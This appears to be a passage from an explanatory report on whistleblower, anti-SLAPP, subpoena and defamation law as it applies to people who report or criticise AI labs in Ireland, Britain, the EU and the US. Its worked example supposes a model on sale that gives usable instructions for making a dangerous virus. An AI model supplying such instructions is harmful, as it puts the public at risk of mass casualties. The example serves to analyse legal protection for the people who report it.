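Recent reform has not dealt with AI. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of reportable wrongdoing from April 2026. Most private employers still have no general duty to set up a reporting channel or investigate reports. Members of Parliament have proposed an Office of the Whistleblower that could set and enforce standards, but none of the bills introduced up to 2025 became law.

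### The same model, reported from Dublin and London

Suppose Niamh, a self-employed tester in Dublin, and Oliver, an employee in London, work for the same lab. They discover that a model on sale in both countries gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus, and that the lab knows and has done nothing. Each reports this to a regulator and later to a newspaper.

Niamh uses the AI Office's tool and sends a copy to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who accepts outside reports and can pass them to a suitable authority. She has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of Article 55. If the lab ends her contract the next week, it must prove it had a justified reason. After three months without appropriate action, or six if the longer period is justified, she can go to the newspaper. She might not have to wait, since an epidemic would be irreversible.

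Oliver writes to the AI Security Institute. The institute is apparently not a prescribed person, so he has to meet the stricter test for telling anyone else. That will be easier if he has already told his manager. He must meet the same test again when he goes to the newspaper, and he cannot sell his story. British law sets no waiting period, but going to the press after a week might be unreasonable if the institute was already investigating. Three months of silence from the institute would help his case.

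The table also covers a version in which the lab has broken no law. In that case, the directive would not protect Niamh, but Irish law would, because it lists danger to health or safety much as British law does.

| Who reports | To the regulator | Later, to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Niamh, if the lab breached the AI Act | Protected | Protected after the deadline, or at once if the danger is imminent or irreversible |
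| Niamh, if it broke no law | Protected by Irish law, not by the directive | Protected by Irish law on similar conditions |
| Oliver, in either case | Probably protected, especially if he told his manager first | Protected if a tribunal finds it reasonable |

If Oliver and Niamh swapped cities and kept the same working arrangements, Oliver would gain the clearer rules that now cover Niamh. Niamh might lose her protection altogether, because a self-employed tester with several clients may not count as a worker in Britain, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

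## What protects a critic who never worked for the lab?

Whistleblower laws generally don't protect an external critic. Suppose the campaigner who called for an investigation of Ines's lab is subpoenaed and then sued, while the lab's allies spread rumours about the campaigner's funding. American law offers reasonable defences against the subpoena and the lawsuit, but little help against the rumours. Using any of these defences costs money.

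### Objecting to a subpoena

A critic's cheapest defence against a lab's subpoena is a written objection, because the lab must then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that judge is normally in the district where the critic must comply, and the lab can require the critic to produce documents only within 100 miles of where they live or work. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project could therefore have fought OpenAI's subpoena in Oklahoma, although a judge there could have sent the dispute to California in exceptional circumstances.

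A judge who orders an outsider to produce documents must protect the outsider from "significant expense". Many courts include the labour of finding and reviewing the documents in that expense, and sometimes lawyers' fees, according to guidance from the U.S. Courts. But the lab can avoid this rule by dropping its demand. Encode objected to OpenAI's demand and OpenAI never went to a judge, so no order required OpenAI to cover Encode's costs.

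The campaigner can also ask a judge to quash the subpoena. *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*, a guide from the law firm Potter Anderson, lists four grounds on which the judge must do so: too little time to comply, too much travel, a demand for privileged material, and undue burden. Judges weigh the burden against the value of the evidence. They can also narrow a subpoena, for instance to the campaigner's messages with the lab's rival.

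### The privilege for supporters and strategy

A campaign group can also object that a subpoena would interfere with its members' right to work together on a political cause. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and been threatened when their names became known. The court reasoned that forced disclosure could discourage people from joining as effectively as a direct restriction would.

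The Ninth Circuit's *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) applied this privilege to a campaign's private discussions. Two same-sex couples were challenging Proposition 8, the ballot measure that had banned same-sex marriage in California. They asked its official backers for every communication about it with any third party. The trial judge thought the privilege protected at most the names of ordinary volunteers, but the appeals court disagreed and set out a test with two steps:

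1. The group shows that disclosure would plausibly discourage people from taking part or speaking freely. The backers of Proposition 8 relied on sworn statements, including one from a committee member who said he would be less willing to discuss strategy in future. The court found the evidence short on detail but sufficient.
2. The other side then has to show that the information is highly relevant to its case, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. The couples failed, partly because the backers had already agreed to hand over everything they had sent to voters.

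The same test applies when a company rather than the government wants the documents. OpenAI's demand for everything Encode had about SB 53 looks much like the couples' request, and OpenAI would probably have struggled to justify it. A request limited to Musk's donations would have been far easier to defend, although Encode could have answered that OpenAI should ask Musk, who was a party to the case. The Midas Project could also have cited the privacy of the people who signed its open letter to OpenAI. The letter had gathered more than 10,000 signatures, and Field reported that the group's messages about it contained private information about signatories.

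In *Perry*, the privilege covered only private messages about strategy among the core group running the campaign, not attempts to recruit supporters or persuade voters. A group's emails to a journalist would probably fall outside it. A group claiming the privilege must also list what it is withholding in enough detail for the other side to dispute the claim, which takes time.

Donors' names may now have stronger protection, at least from the government. New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed an anti-abortion charity for its donors' names, phone numbers and employers. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the demand harmed the charity as soon as the attorney general made it, even though no court had enforced it. A promise to keep the names confidential did not remove the harm. The decision settled only whether the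 charity could sue, and it concerned a state official. A nonprofit could still cite the Court's reasoning against a lab, since donors may fear a powerful company as well as a hostile official.

Critics who win the legal argument against a subpoena may still hand over documents. Opponents of Proposition 8 also received subpoenas, among them the ACLU of Northern California. It welcomed the *Perry* ruling as protection for allied groups, but then agreed to turn over documents so that the judge could decide the case without further delay.

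### Defeating a lawsuit early

Suppose the campaigner wrote that the lab had "faked" its two weeks of biological testing, and the lab sues for defamation. The campaigner's best protection in California is the state's anti-SLAPP law, section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure.

The campaigner has 60 days from receiving the complaint to file a special motion to strike it. Filing the motion pauses the exchange of evidence, which is often the most expensive part of a lawsuit. The campaigner first has to show that the claim arises from protected activity, such as a public statement on an issue of public interest. The Digital Media Law Project's *Anti-SLAPP Law in California* explains that they do not have to prove the lab meant to silence them. A post about whether a company tests for biological weapons would easily qualify as protected activity.

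The lab then has to show, with sworn statements and documents, that it will probably win. It might produce logs of 14 days of testing and an email showing that the campaigner had read them before posting. The case could then continue, and the campaigner would keep paying their own lawyer. If the lab lacked such evidence, the judge would strike the claim and order the lab to pay the campaigner's legal fees. Because a losing lab pays these fees, some lawyers will take a strong case without charging the client. A campaigner who filed a frivolous motion would have to pay the lab's fees for it.

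Protection varies widely by state. Most states have an anti-SLAPP law, but some of these laws cover only statements made to the government, and others do not make a losing plaintiff pay the critic's legal fees. North Dakota has no such law, and in March 2025 a jury there ordered Greenpeace organisations to pay a pipeline company more than $660 million over protests against its pipeline. The judge later cut that amount by about half.

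Congress has never passed a federal anti-SLAPP law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply state ones. Federal courts in California apply much of that state's law, section 425.16, to claims under state law. Courts in several other regions refuse to apply such laws, because the federal rules already set out when a judge may end a case before trial and do not require the plaintiff to show that it will probably win. A company that can choose where to sue can therefore avoid the stronger laws, as X Corp.'s choice of a federal court in Texas showed.

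### Why these laws rarely stop a subpoena

An anti-SLAPP motion would not have helped the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. California's anti-SLAPP law lets a judge strike a "cause of action", meaning a legal claim against someone, but a subpoena is only a demand for information. The California Court of Appeal held in 2008 that the law does not cover a request for a subpoena. In that case, a New York rabbi, Mordecai Tendler, wanted Google to identify bloggers who had criticised him. The bloggers filed an anti-SLAPP motion and won legal fees, but the court reversed the award.

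One of the three judges, McAdams, agreed reluctantly and urged the legislature to consider extending the law, warning that some people would use subpoenas solely to silence critics. California has since adopted a rule on legal fees, according to Public Citizen's *Tendler v. Doe*, but it targets attempts to unmask anonymous internet users for lawsuits in other states. The rule would not have covered Encode, because OpenAI already knew who its critics were and was litigating in California.

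### Lawsuits in Europe

The European Union adopted its own anti-SLAPP law, Directive (EU) 2024/1069, in April 2024. It protects anyone who takes part in public debate, including campaigners and academics. A judge can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant has to show that the claim has substance. The judge can also make the claimant deposit money towards the critic's costs, and can penalise a company for bringing an abusive case.

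These rules apply only to civil cases with a cross-border element. They would cover a case in which a Californian lab sued a Dublin campaigner in Ireland. If the lab's Irish subsidiary sued over a post that concerned only Ireland, the case might count as domestic, and the campaigner would have to rely on whatever extra protection Irish law provided. The European Commission has recommended that countries protect people in domestic cases too, but the recommendation isn't binding.

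The directive also covers lawsuits brought outside Europe. Courts in EU countries must refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if the claim was manifestly unfounded or abusive under their own law. A European critic can also seek compensation at home if an American company sues them abusively in the United States. Greenpeace International, which is based in Amsterdam, brought the first prominent test case in 2025 against the pipeline company that had sued it in North Dakota.

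Member countries had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. Malta did so in 2024, but Germany still had only a bill at the end of 2025. Delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where a 2023 anti-SLAPP statute covers only claims connected with economic crime.

### Journalists and their sources

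Journalists have an extra defence when a lab tries to identify their sources. California's constitution prevents judges from holding them in contempt for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished material. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple tried to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two websites. A California appeals court held that the sites' publishers had the same protection as newspaper reporters.

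No federal statute gives journalists this protection, but many federal courts recognise a weaker version. In the Ninth Circuit, that version also covers authors who gather information to publish it. The Midas Project could have argued that it covered its confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff for *The OpenAI Files*. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996) that British courts were wrong to order a journalist to reveal who had leaked a company's business plan.

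A lab could instead sue a news outlet for encouraging an insider to break a confidentiality agreement. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, CBS pulled an interview with the tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand in the 1990s after its lawyers warned of such a suit. CBS eventually broadcast the interview, but the threat had delayed it without anyone going to court.

### Suing over a smear

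Defamation law rarely helps a critic when a lab or its allies attack their reputation. American courts usually treat someone who joins a public controversy as a public figure on that subject. A public figure has to prove that the statement was false and that the speaker acted with "actual malice", which means knowing the statement was false or seriously doubting its truth.

Most attacks on AI critics would fail this test or be exempt from it. "Fear-mongering" is an opinion, and the statement that Jaan Tallinn funds three campaign groups and owns part of Anthropic is true. A false claim that Musk controlled a nonprofit could be defamatory, but OpenAI raised its suspicions in court proceedings, and California gives almost complete protection to statements made there. A critic who sued would also have to hand over their own messages, and might face an anti-SLAPP motion from the lab and have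 to pay its legal fees.

The actual malice standard protects critics too. A well-known lab is likely to be a public figure, so a critic should not lose a defamation case over an honest mistake about the lab's testing. English law protects critics less, because defendants generally have to prove that the statement was true or that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest.

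### What one subpoena costs

The *Tendler* case gives a rough idea of what it costs to fight a subpoena before a judge. The bloggers' lawyers spent about 64 hours on it in 2006 and asked for $40,496. The trial judge awarded $20,330, but the appeals court reversed the order. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 65% since 2006, so those sums would be about $67,000 and $34,000 today.

A three-person nonprofit that objects and hears nothing more would pay less in legal fees. Nathan Calvin estimated that free lawyers saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in a dispute that never reached a judge. A reasonable range is therefore $5,000 to $30,000 for an objection and some negotiation, and $35,000 to $70,000 if a judge has to decide. For The Midas Project, which took in less than $75,000 in a year, $70,000 would have been almost its entire income.

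These figures are uncertain because the bloggers' bill included work on the anti-SLAPP motion, which a nonprofit would not need, and left out the search through years of email that a nonprofit would have to do. If one of the group's three employees spent a month on that search, a third of its staff would be unavailable for other work. An appeal would add to the cost.

### Where critics can get help

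Free lawyers are the most valuable help for a small group, but they choose their cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Citizen, two nonprofits, represented the bloggers in *Tendler*. The main sources of support differ in whom they serve:

| Organisation | Whom it mainly helps | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Citizen | People facing legal action over online speech | Free representation in selected cases |
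| Protect the Protest | Activists and nonprofits facing SLAPPs | Help with finding lawyers and publicising the case |
| Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press | Journalists in the United States | A free legal hotline and some representation |
| Media Defence | Journalists around the world | Money for legal defence and help from lawyers |
| Security Research Legal Defense Fund | Good-faith security researchers | Grants towards legal fees |
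| AIWI | Insiders at AI companies | Confidential advice, including questions to outside experts |
| The Signals Network | Technology whistleblowers | Legal, psychological and safety support |

The two organisations that know most about AI or technology companies mainly serve insiders. A campaign group with no inside source has to compete for help against everyone else companies have sued or subpoenaed. Someone who tests models might qualify for the security researchers' fund if their work resembled a search for security flaws, but it is less clear that testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice would qualify.

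Media liability insurance can pay for defending a defamation suit, and some policies cover subpoenas. A group needs to buy it before a dispute starts, because insurers may refuse to sell it afterwards, as they did with Johnston. People who receive subpoenas can also share what they learn with each other. Johnston found out from a lawyer and other subpoenaed groups that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI had demanded.

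### The case against stronger protection

Companies sometimes need evidence that only a critic has. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary has said the company mainly wants to reveal who funds the advocacy groups that criticise it, and whether their backers own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars. If a rival were paying for a campaign through intermediaries, it might deny it, and the group's records could be the best proof. A complete ban on subpoenas to advocacy groups would protect front organisations as well as honest ones. It would also protect groups that the labs fund, such as the child-safety coalition backed by OpenAI.

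False statements can also do harm. A false report that a hospital's AI system had killed patients could ruin a small company and lead doctors to abandon a useful tool. *You just got SLAPPed; What now?* (Boyer and Persoff, 2016) explains that California's law makes plaintiffs show strong evidence within months of suing, usually before they can demand any from the other side. This is hardest when the proof of what a speaker knew is in the speaker's own messages. The Internet Defamation Blog's *Subpoenas not subject to anti-SLAPP in Internet Defamation Case* argues that people would find it much harder to defend their reputations if requesting evidence by subpoena could trigger an anti-SLAPP motion.

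These are good objections to blocking subpoenas, but not to making companies pay for excessive ones. Lawmakers could require a company that subpoenas an outside advocacy group to cover the group's reasonable legal costs whenever a judge narrows the subpoena or the company drops it after an objection. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have asked Encode about Musk's money, but it would have had a reason to leave out questions about SB 53.
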